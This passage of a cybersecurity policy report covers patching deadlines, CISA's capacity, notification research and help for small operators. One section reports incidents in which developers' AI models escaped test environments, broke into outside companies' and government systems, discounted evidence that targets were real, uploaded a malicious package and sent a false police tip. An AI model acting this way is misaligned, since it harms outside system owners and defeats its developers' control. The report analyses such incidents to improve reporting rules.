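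Even a permanent renewal would leave gaps for AI developers. The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of exploiting a flaw or getting around a security control. That probably covers an AI company that passes on a criminal's attack commands, but it may not cover one that warns of what its next model will be able to do, since the warning describes a capability and no attack has taken place. K&L Gates also doubts that companies can assume the law covers everything they send to Gold Eagle, because part of its work runs through a university platform.

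### A smaller CISA

CISA now has fewer people to receive warnings and pass them on. The legal website Consilium Law reports that the administration's fiscal year 2026 budget proposed cutting the agency's workforce by 29%, from 3,292 to 2,324. According to an internal memo, about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The ransomware warnings are especially vulnerable to staff losses because they depend on a few experienced people. David Stern, who led that work, left in December 2025 after the department reportedly ordered him to move to another agency.

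CISA has also lost some of its partnerships. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security disbanded an advisory council that had let companies and officials discuss threats in private. That September CISA stopped funding the Multi-State ISAC, which warned state and local governments about attacks, and the centre began charging for membership. Small towns that most need the warnings may struggle to pay for them.

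Other parts of the government are taking over some of CISA's role. In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA was absent from the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

The administration presents its changes at CISA partly as an end to work that it says restricted free speech. The agency also had failures before the cuts, including the loss of 71% of its indicator service's participants between 2020 and 2023. But a smaller agency will find it harder to have knowledgeable people contact victims, which is what worked best.

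### When the intruder is a developer's own model

In 2026 several AI developers had to report attacks that their own models had carried out during tests.

| Developer | What its models did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escaped from a test into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face disclosed it in July, followed by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
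| Meta | Entered another company's systems | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |
| Anthropic | Took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies | Anthropic disclosed them on 9 October |

Anthropic's September assessment explains how the four break-ins by its models happened. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real, and one model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Any programmer who installed the package would have needed a warning within hours.

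Some warnings came much too late. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little damage because the site marked it as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". After finding this and similar cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Existing AI laws probably required few of these reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers:

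- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

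No one appears to have been hurt in the 2026 incidents, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four break-ins. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's escaped models met the last condition, but the case is not clear.

In January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will shorten the deadline to 72 hours for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. But lawmakers modelled the final version closely on California's law, so similar break-ins could still fall outside it. The deadlines also start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice what its model did can still report on time.

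The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta has not signed, comes closer to covering these cases. Developers that sign it promise to tell the EU's AI Office within five days about a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. They could still dispute whether a breach was serious, or whether the promise applies to a model they have not released.

Other laws and contracts fill only part of the gap. US rules require listed companies to disclose incidents that matter to investors, and Covington (2026) points out that some companies must also notify others of AI-related events too minor to count as incidents. But an AI developer rarely has a contract with a stranger whose server its model enters.

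A more useful rule would require developers who discover that their model has entered an outside system without permission to tell the system's owner within a day, even if the model did no damage. The owner could then look for stolen data or altered files while the evidence was fresh. A few days later, the developer could report the technical cause to a regulator and other developers. If one company found that a faulty setting had connected its tests to the internet, the others could check their own settings right away. California keeps individual incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries once a year, which is too slow to warn owners or other developers in time to act.

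The rule would need a threshold for public notices, because models that browse the web will make many trivial mistakes. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches suggests that publicising every mistake could do more harm than good. Developers could log minor cases and let the regulator inspect the records, which would also show how long developers take to notice what their models have done.

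## Getting fixes installed

A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters said it had broken into the FBI's job site, and the breach exposed personal details of thousands of the bureau's employees. A patch existed, but a contractor maintaining the system had failed to install it, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026).

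### Why operators wait

Operators often have good reasons to delay installing a fix. A hospital may worry that a patch for its scan-sharing program will stop the program from working with a ten-year-old scanner, so it tests the patch on a spare machine first. Installing the patch may then mean restarting a server that the emergency department uses all night. A power station may have only one planned shutdown a year in which to install patches. Some equipment cannot be patched at all, because the maker has to approve every change or has gone out of business.

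For most flaws, waiting can even be cheaper. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that would cost the hospital $200,000, and two weeks of testing would catch the problem. Installing the patch at once then has an expected cost of $2,000. If attackers are using the flaw, the hospital might face a 1% chance of a $10 million break-in during those two weeks. Waiting would then have an expected cost of $100,000, so the hospital should install the patch immediately. But by Mosk's count, attackers use only about 1.4% of flaws within a month. If the hospital knows nothing more about a flaw, waiting has an expected cost of about $1,400, which is less than the $2,000 for installing at once. Installing at once becomes cheaper when attackers use more than 2% of flaws, and AI could easily push the share past that.

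Many operators also don't know what they own. In March 2017 the credit bureau Equifax told its staff to patch Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, within 48 hours. Its scans missed a customer complaints site that used the tool, so nobody knew the deadline applied to it. Attackers got in through that site in May, well after the deadline, and stole the data of about 147 million people.

### Deadlines and the KEV catalogue

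A binding operational directive is a compulsory order to US federal civilian agencies, as CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains. That directive, issued in November 2021, created the KEV catalogue and required agencies to fix every flaw on it by a set date. According to *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is credible evidence that attackers are using it, and a patch or other remedy exists. The catalogue therefore cannot help with a zero-day until operators have a remedy.

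The catalogue started with 290 flaws. Agencies had two weeks to fix about a third of them and six months for the rest, according to NetSec.News' *CISA Issues Deadline to Federal Agencies to Patch Hundreds of Known Vulnerabilities*. From the spring of 2022, most new entries had a three-week deadline. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek notes that the directive set no penalty for missed deadlines.

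The security ratings company Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations to see how quickly they fixed flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalog. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, reported that half of listed flaws were gone after 175 days, while it took 621 days for half of unlisted flaws to be gone. Organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by CISA's deadline. Federal agencies were 63% more likely than others to meet the deadline, which would mean they fixed roughly 65% on time.

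Bitsight sells security data, and its scans could detect only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. A bigger problem is that listed flaws tend to be more serious than unlisted ones and attacks make news, so operators might have fixed them quickly without any list. Comparing flaws of similar severity removes part of this difference. Organisations fixed critical listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as critical unlisted ones, but fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed whether or not they were listed, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*.

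Comparing federal agencies with other organisations gives better evidence about deadlines, because both groups face the same listed flaws but only agencies have to fix them on time. CISA also reported that by 2023 the share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies, but by only 31% at the state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used its scanning service. If agencies would otherwise have improved as much as the second group, the directive made their share 59% lower than it would have been. However, agencies also had dashboards showing their open flaws, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference, and CISA was assessing its own programme.

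Since then, the work has grown faster than teams' capacity to do it. Verizon's 2026 data breach report found that organisations fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* and CISA officials. Qualys, which sells patching tools, found a similar pattern in a billion repair records. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63% over four years, while the number of flaws organisations handled grew 6.5-fold. On those figures, they were closing roughly five and a half times as many flaws within a week as before, but not enough to keep up with the increase.

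### Three days for the most dangerous flaws

Section 2(c) of Executive Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to issue new directives on defending civilian agencies. CISA published Binding Operational Directive 26-04 eight days after the order, on 10 June 2026. According to CISA's summary (2026), the directive tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off the others. The order required only "appropriate and expeditious action" from the officials responsible for military and national security systems, which CISA's directives do not cover.

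Agencies sort each flaw by the four criteria in CISA's patching rules. Suppose a veterans' hospital runs the scan-sharing program on a server that anyone can reach from the internet, and the flaw is in the KEV catalogue. If attackers can automate the whole attack, or if it would give them full control of the server, the hospital has three days to fix the flaw, including weekends (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies have 14 or 60 days to fix less urgent flaws, and some can wait for the next major upgrade. The hospital can change its deadline by taking the server off the internet (Inside Privacy, *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*).

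In the most urgent cases, the agency must also check whether intruders are already inside, because patching a flaw does not remove anyone who has already used it. In its guidance, CISA tells staff to save the machine's memory before patching, because a restart would erase traces of the attack, and to finish a report on their findings within 72 hours of the flaw's listing.

At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If that agency had 10,000 open flaws, it would have to fix 100 of them within three days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Even if each of 100 agencies independently had a 95%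 chance of meeting a deadline, the chance that all of them would meet it is less than 1%.

Putting off the other flaws is also risky, because the directive ranks flaws one at a time and attackers can combine several minor ones, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the Linux kernel. Agencies should reassess deferred flaws on their most important machines whenever a stronger model appears.

It is too early to tell whether agencies are complying. They had until 7 August to update their policies, and the repair deadlines don't apply until 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, set the same December date for its providers, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. Providers that don't follow its rules after that lose their certification, a much stronger incentive than the 2021 directive gave agencies. FedRAMP also requires providers to assume that attackers can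 automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise, which is sensible now that AI agents can carry out long attacks on their own.

The directive binds other contractors only if their contracts require compliance, so it directs agencies to review those contracts. The FBI breach shows why these reviews matter.

Deadlines that start when CISA confirms an attack also leave attackers with a head start, as the PHP2Shell flaws showed in October. On Tuesday the 27th, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to address the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). Thursday was eight days after the patch and twelve days after the first attempted attacks. In August, attackers tried to exploit a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, within two days of its patch, according to SANS, a security training institute,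 so an agency that used all three days would have been too late.

For flaws like these, operators need to patch before any official confirms an attack. Colleen Ferranti, an FBI official, said in September that organisations could no longer rely on quarterly patching and should patch continuously, starting with the greatest risks (*FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries* (Starks, 2026)).

### Warning operators directly

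CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies, as its official Chris Butera told AFCEA, a defence technology association. It can advise everyone else, but operators who don't know they run the faulty program may ignore the advice. However, anyone can scan the internet for machines with a known flaw and notify their operators.

In 2014, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether notifying network operators led them to patch Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. Popular websites had patched quickly at first, and two days after disclosure about 11% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Progress then slowed, and about 3% remained vulnerable almost two months after disclosure. Three weeks after disclosure, the researchers scanned the internet for vulnerable machines, looked up the contact addresses for their networks and randomly divided the contacts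 into two groups. They emailed the first group immediately and the second more than a week later. Before the second group was emailed, operators in the first had patched 39.5% of their machines, compared with 26.8% in the second.

That is a large effect for an email, although most of the machines in the first group remained unpatched. Heartbleed was also on the evening news, so recipients already knew what the message was about. Many operators left the repair unfinished. The flaw could expose the secret keys that protect a site's traffic, but only about 10% of vulnerable sites replaced their security certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the same key.

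In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li and colleagues (2016) tested which kind of message works best. They wrote to thousands of contacts about three less famous problems: industrial control systems open to the internet, gaps in firewalls for the newer type of internet address, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. Some contacts received a few lines and others a detailed explanation. The researchers also tried adding a link to a website, translating the message, and reporting through national response teams instead of directly to the network. A control group received nothing at first.

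Detailed emails sent directly to the network's own contact worked best, raising the share of contacts who took action by at most about 11 percentage points over the control group. Reports sent through national teams were less effective, and translation didn't help. Most of the effect came within days. Most contacts never acted, those who did often fixed only some of their machines, and a second email produced no further improvement. AI can make such messages cheaper to write and send, but the results give little reason to think that more reminders would help.

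A message works better if the recipient cannot ignore it. Çetin and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers of an internet provider whose devices, such as cameras and home routers, had picked up the Mirai malware. The provider emailed some customers, which made no observable difference. It cut others off from most of the internet and showed them a page of instructions, and 92% of those infections were gone within two weeks. Many would have cleared up anyway, since restarting a device removes Mirai, and 58% to 74% of infections disappeared among customers who received no notice. Restricting a household's connection for a few days is also easier to justify than cutting off a hospital.

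Governments have both notified owners of vulnerable devices and intervened on their systems directly. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 notices to organisations whose internet-facing devices had flaws that ransomware gangs were using. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline. Some of those owners would have acted anyway, but CISA had no control group to show how many. In 2021 a US court let the FBI delete attackers' tools from hundreds of private Microsoft Exchange servers whose owners had not removed them. The FBI did not patch the servers, so their owners still had to.

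### Updates that install themselves

Automatic updates avoid the need to persuade people to install fixes. Nappa and colleagues (2015) used data from Symantec's security software to follow 8.4 million computers over five years. They examined 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, including browsers and document readers. When an exploit for a flaw appeared, typically no more than 14% of vulnerable machines had the patch. Patches reached users significantly faster when programs updated automatically.

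The way software installs updates strongly affects how quickly users get them. In 2009 Duebendorfer and Frei compared how quickly browser users moved to a new version. Three weeks after a release, 97% of active Chrome users had the new version, which Chrome installed silently. Firefox, which asked its users first, reached 85%, and Opera, which required a full installation each time, reached 24%. The gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between the browsers' users. By the exposure formula, if automatic updates reached half the remaining machines every two days instead of every 30, exposure to a flaw that attackers use from day 1 would fall from 42 days to about 2.

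Updating one program may not remove a flaw from a machine, because another program may contain the same code. Nappa and colleagues found 80 flaws in code that two programs shared. The makers released their patches a median of 11 days apart, and as many as 118 days apart. Many users patched one program but not the other.

Automatic updates can also be too slow against the fastest attacks. WordPress has installed security updates by default since 2013, but a site normally checks for them only twice a day. Attackers began using the July 2026 flaw about 90 minutes after the patch came out, when only about one site in eight would have made its regular check. Software makers can shorten this delay by using a central server to trigger updates immediately.

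From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to turn on automatic security updates by default where this suits the product, while letting users postpone or refuse them. Manufacturers must also release security fixes separately from new features when technically possible, which helps because some people turn off updates after one rearranges a program they depend on. Automatic updating by default makes most sense for browsers, phones and home routers, but a water company should be able to refuse an automatic restart of the computer that controls its pumps.

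### When the update is the problem

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an automatic update to customers' Windows computers. The update contained instructions for recognising attacks, not a fix for a vulnerability, but it went out through the same kind of channel as a fix. The new instructions used 21 inputs, while the program on the computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time about 8.5 million machines had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurance analyst Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

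CrowdStrike had tested the file with a checking tool, which itself contained an error, and had then sent it to everyone at once. A staged rollout would have limited the damage. The maker sends the update to a small share of machines, watches for crashes and continues only if there are none. With the same number of machines and an invented schedule, it might look like this:

| Hours after release | Share of machines that have the update | Machines down if the maker spots the fault at this stage |
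|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1% | 85,000 |
| 4 to 12 | 10% | 850,000 |
| From 12 | 100% | 8.5 million |

This schedule delays the average machine by about 11 hours. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to notice the fault and withdraw the file, so the fault would almost certainly have shown up in the first stage. For an ordinary flaw, avoiding 99% of the crashes is well worth an 11-hour delay. But if attackers can build an exploit from the patch in 90 minutes, the first stage gives them the patch while nearly all other machines are still waiting for it. In that case, the maker can shorten each stage to an hour or less, or start with the machines most exposed to attack.

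Makers can also catch rare faults more easily than their customers can. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a hospital that tests it on five machines has about a 0.5% chance of seeing the problem. A maker that first releases it to 85,000 machines would expect about 85 crashes. Customers can still find conflicts with their own unusual equipment, but they gain little from repeating the maker's tests on standard software.

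Machines need a way to recover from a bad update that gets through, such as keeping the previous version and returning to it automatically if the new one fails to start. CrowdStrike's customers had no such fallback. Many computers crashed before they could download the corrected file, so staff had to delete the faulty file by hand on each one. But returning to an old version also brings back its flaws. In 2024, the researcher Alon Leviev showed that an attacker could secretly return a fully updated Windows machine to vulnerable versions of its components. Software makers therefore have to control who can start a rollback and how far back it can go.

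Attackers can also take over the update channel. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update in which Russian spies had hidden a back door. The malicious code waited up to two weeks before doing anything, so a staged rollout lasting hours would have missed it. Automatic updating needs strong protection for the systems where makers build and sign their software, because one break-in there can reach every customer at once.

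### Systems that cannot take the patch

Some systems, such as servers whose version of PHP is too old for the PHP2Shell fixes, will stay vulnerable for years. The simplest protection is to take them off the internet, so that an attacker has to get into the organisation's network first. Staff who need remote access can go through a gateway that checks who they are. The gateway becomes a target and needs prompt patches, but one gateway is easier to look after than many old servers.

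The UK's National Audit Office concluded that the health service organisations hit by WannaCry could have guarded against infection by managing their internet-facing firewalls, whether or not they had installed Microsoft's patch. The malware attacked a file-sharing service that did not need to accept connections from unknown computers on the internet.

Operators can also separate an old machine from the rest of the network. A hospital scanner may need to exchange data only with the image archive and one control desk, so a firewall can block everything else. An intruder who takes over a receptionist's laptop then cannot use it to reach the scanner. Separation protects less well against the newest AI models, as AISI's Zero Energy test showed, although a router fault helped the models in that test and no security team was watching. On a working network, an alarm that goes off whenever the scanner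 contacts an unfamiliar machine would give staff a chance to step in.

If a vulnerable system has to stay reachable, the operator can use a virtual patch, which is a rule that tells a device in front of the system to block requests resembling an attack. For the flawed file routine in the scan-sharing program, the rule might reject any file name containing the characters that lead out of the scans folder. The operator can add the rule within minutes, without restarting the program. But the flaw remains, and attackers can get around the rule just as they can get around a careless patch. When Log4Shell became public in 2021, security companies quickly blocked requests containing a piece of text typical of the attack, and attackers soon found ways to disguise it. An AI model can try thousands of disguises, though defenders can also use a model to test their rule first.

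Virtual patches can go wrong in the same way as updates. On 5 December 2025 the internet company Cloudflare was changing its filters to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It rolled out the main change gradually, but then switched off an internal testing tool through a different system, which applied the setting everywhere within seconds. That exposed an old bug, and websites accounting for about 28% of the traffic Cloudflare handled returned errors for around 25 minutes.

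Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider may not have to repair a flaw fully if it makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. That is reasonable while someone keeps checking that the protection works, but temporary measures tend to become permanent. CISA has set a limit for routers, firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network. In February 2026, it ordered federal agencies to list the devices whose makers no longer supply patches and to remove them within 12 to 18 months.

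## Protecting organisations that cannot keep up

A federal agency that has to replace its old routers has a budget and staff for the job, but a town's water company may have one technician, who also looks after the phones. Water systems are among the most vulnerable infrastructure in the United States, according to Cybersecurity Dive, because their staff are overworked, their budgets are small, and they depend on ageing control equipment that they can rarely switch off. Since 27 July 2026, hackers have been targeting two models of Rockwell controller that US water companies use to run their equipment, according to FDD (2026), a think tank.

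Many hospitals, schools and small firms also cannot meet a three-day patch deadline or search their own software with a frontier model. They need protections that take little work to run and that still help when attackers get a better model.

### An attacker who needed no new flaws

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) gives the example of a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login factor, such as a code sent to the user's phone. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) appears to describe the same case.

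Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls that also let staff connect from home. The attacker scanned for devices whose management pages could be reached from the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had used a flaw in the devices.

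The attacker then downloaded each device's settings, which contained more passwords and a plan of the network, and used AI-written scripts to sort the settings. In some organisations the attacker went on to copy the whole password database and tried to reach the backup servers, which is often the last step before ransomware. In one case the attacker gave an AI service the complete layout of a victim's network and asked for a step-by-step plan to get further in.

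Amazon knows all this because the attacker left plans and tools on an unprotected server. The attacker's notes also record many failures. When the victim had installed patches or closed unneeded connections, the attacker usually could not adapt and moved on to an easier target.

Basic measures therefore worked well against this attacker. But the campaign predated Claude Mythos Preview, and newer models can repair a failed exploit themselves. An attacker using one would have less reason to move on.

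### What holds against a stronger model

Some protections work by closing a way in, so they depend less on the attacker's skill or speed than patching does.

| Protection | What it stops | How a capable attacker might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| A second login factor | Logins with a stolen or guessed password | Tricking the user, or using a flaw in the login system |
| No connection from the internet | Direct attacks from outside | Entering through another machine or a supplier |
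| Automatic updates | Use of flaws that have a patch | Attacking before the patch arrives |
| An offline backup | Deletion of every copy of the data | Corrupting the data for months before anyone notices |

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies that measured how well security measures work. Attack surface management, which means finding and reducing what outsiders can reach, was consistently the most effective, followed by prompt patching. Reducing what outsiders can reach suits small organisations because much of the work is only needed once. Taking the management pages off the internet would have closed the FortiGate attacker's way in, even with the same weak passwords.

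### How much a second login factor helps

*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of login protection for business accounts. Meyer and colleagues work at Microsoft and studied the company's own login system. Break-ins are hard to count because many victims just change their password and tell nobody, and Microsoft cannot inspect every account by hand. So its specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022.

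The researchers then estimated the total number of break-ins with the benchmark-multiplier method, which epidemiologists use to count things that people under-report. If reviewers confirmed 1,500 break-ins and a random sample suggests that these are 2.5% of the total, the estimate is 1,500 / 0.025, or 60,000.

| | With a second factor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed break-ins | 1,525 | 15,195 |
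| Estimated share of all break-ins | 2.2% to 3.0% | 0.18% to 0.26% |
| Estimated total | 59,414 | 7,085,925 |
| Share of accounts broken into | 0.0079% | 1.0071% |

On these figures, a second factor reduces the risk by 99.2%. The confirmed cases alone would imply a reduction of about 91%. The difference comes from the adjustment in the second row, which multiplies the break-ins without a second factor by far more than those with one. Organisations that require a second factor are probably also more careful in other ways, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

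A second test partly avoids this problem. Meyer and colleagues studied 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and where attackers had tried to use a leaked password. The attackers got past the second factor in only 1.44% of cases, or about 113 accounts. Without it, they would presumably have got into most of the 7,861, since they already had the right password. They got past text message codes in 1.66% of cases and a phone app in about 1%.

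Extra login checks are less effective against an attacker who studies one person. In a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, they stopped all automated attacks and 96% of bulk phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks. AI can write a personal message to every employee of a thousand firms, so bulk phishing may become as effective as targeted phishing is now. If it does, the share that gets past these checks would rise from 4% to 24% on Google's figures. Physical security keys and passkeys resist phishing better because they check the website's address and do not work on a fake page. Google found no successful phishing of users who relied only on security keys.

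### Cyber Essentials and the careful firms

The UK encourages small organisations to adopt five basic controls together through a certificate called Cyber Essentials: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on users' access and protection against malware. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) says the scheme aims to stop common attacks, including those by low-skilled attackers using ready-made tools. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, while an outsider tests them for the "Plus" version.

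Ministers often cite insurance data showing that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim, as in the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. But careful firms choose to certify, so the figure doesn't show how much certification itself reduces claims. Suppose 10% of ordinary firms make a claim each year, compared with 0.8% of firms that take security seriously. If only the serious firms certify, certified firms will be 92% less likely to claim even if certification has no effect.

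NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a case that provides better evidence. A large wealth management company asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to get the Plus certificate, and security incidents fell by around 80%. Most of these businesses certified because the company asked them to, so the result is a better guide to ordinary firms. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved other things at the same time.

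By February 2024, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or about 0.6%, held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a British defence think tank, said such low take-up made it hard to know whether the scheme was good value. Even if certification prevented 92% of claims by certified organisations, certifying 0.6% of organisations would prevent only about 0.6% of claims nationally, assuming all organisations faced the same risk beforehand.

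Since 3 November 2026, small and medium-sized firms have paid 75% less for certification, which now costs them between £80 and £125 plus tax, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Large companies that have signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge can also refer groups of suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers get a free adviser. The department estimates that a significant attack costs an average of £195,000. If a firm pays £125 and spends £2,000 of staff time on meeting the standard, certification is worthwhile if it cuts the yearly chance of such an attack by at least 1.1 percentage points. Most of that cost is staff time, so a free adviser may help more than a cheaper certificate.

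### Protection that someone else runs

A school with no security staff benefits most from services that require no effort on its part. The NCSC has run several since 2017 under the name Active Cyber Defence. One finds fake websites and asks hosting companies to remove them. Another, for public bodies, checks each internet address a computer looks up and blocks known malicious sites, so a teacher who clicks on a bad link gets an error page.

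The NCSC reported that, in the programme's first year, the typical lifetime of a site impersonating the UK government fell from 42 hours to 10, and the UK's share of the world's phishing sites fell from about 5% to about 3%. The fall in share is more convincing than a fall in the number of UK sites would be, because it allows for worldwide changes. Some criminals, though, probably moved their sites to other countries. AI makes replacement sites cheaper to build, so the NCSC may have to remove many more to get the same result.

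Scanning services look for weaknesses from outside and tell the owner. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the UK's central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix weaknesses in government systems from 50 days to eight (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). If these are averages and attacks begin a day after the patch, the exposure formula gives a fall in exposure from about 49 days to seven. The figures have no comparison group, and they come from government departments, which have IT staff who can act on a warning.

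CISA scans the internet-facing systems of American organisations for free if they sign up. It says that participants typically reduce their exposure by about 40% in the first year, but the organisations that sign up are probably more careful than most. Organisations that CISA only scanned improved much less than federal agencies, which had to fix the flaws in the KEV catalogue. Scanning seems to help, but it helps more when someone has the duty and the means to fix the flaws it finds.

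AI could make these services more thorough. In two British pilots, it helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A central team can check the AI's findings once for thousands of organisations, which is far cheaper than giving each one a model and a security analyst.

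### What is funded and what is only announced

On 12 October 2026 the UK government said it would extend the two pilots, prepare for serious incidents involving AI agents, and consider adding rules on AI incidents and near misses to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Budget, which HM Treasury previewed on 24 October in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), provided funding. The National Cyber Action Plan came out on 9 December.

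In the United States, most new ideas for helping small operators are still requests or advice. In August more than 100 technology, security and financial firms called for infrastructure operators to get wider access to defensive AI, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). CISA has started CI Fortify, a programme to prepare operators for downtime and working offline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) describes a 100-day volunteer effort to help small operators of services people need to survive, such as water, power and medical care.

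| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million in the Budget |
| UK Cyber Shield, to detect and respond to attacks with AI agents | £60 million in the Budget, including £25 million for a fund to support British companies |
| UK unit to monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI agents | £40 million in the Budget |
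| AI defences for UK public services | £24 million in the Budget |
| Cheaper Cyber Essentials certificates | Available since 3 November |
| UK rules on AI incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| UK ban on ransomware payments by public bodies and some infrastructure operators | Announced |
| CISA's CI Fortify | Started, mainly as preparation and advice |
| Guidance from the Fragile Foundations Sprint | Due after the sprint ends on 10 December |
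| Wider AI access for small US operators | Requested by industry |

The four sums in the table add up to the £194 million for cyber defence that the government cites in the Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action* (2026). Divided among 5 million organisations, that is about £39 each, so the money can only pay for shared services. The Budget gives AISI another £120 million, but that is for testing and research. Martin points out in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan's largest figure, £2.5 billion for military cyber capabilities, was already in June's defence plan.

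Apart from the payment ban and related reporting duties, the plan relies mainly on voluntary action. It asks businesses to join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and practise recovering from attacks, and asks larger companies to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. When the Cyber Resilience Pledge started in July, fewer than 15 of the 350 largest listed companies signed, although ministers had written to all 350. More than 230 businesses had signed by November. The government says it "will not hesitate to intervene further" if progress is too slow, but it has not said how it will decide.

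Earlier American funding shows how little reaches each small body. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, with at least 80% for local governments. The country has about 90,000 local governments, including water and school districts, so the local share averaged about $9,000 each over the four years. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for local operators, as well as governments and companies, to watch constantly for attacks and repair weaknesses quickly with the help of AI, but a small water district could not do much of that with $9,000.

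More money for AI tools would not solve the whole problem. Experts consulted by GAO said the obstacles include cost, a shortage of AI skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the organisations it focuses on are unlikely to use AI defences at all. It also objects that policymakers get most of their advice from security vendors and large companies, which care mainly about keeping data secret, whereas a water company cares mainly about keeping the water running.

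Small organisations may get more from AI if the providers that already run their computers use it for them. One provider can protect hundreds of clinics, but a break-in there can reach all of them. Amazon found groups of compromised FortiGate devices that probably belonged to such providers. The UK's bill would regulate some of these providers for the first time. Defenders also need a way to carry on if the AI fails or its supplier withdraws it. GAO suggests keeping simpler, rule-based tools or manual procedures ready for the most important security tasks.

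### Will familiar controls be enough?

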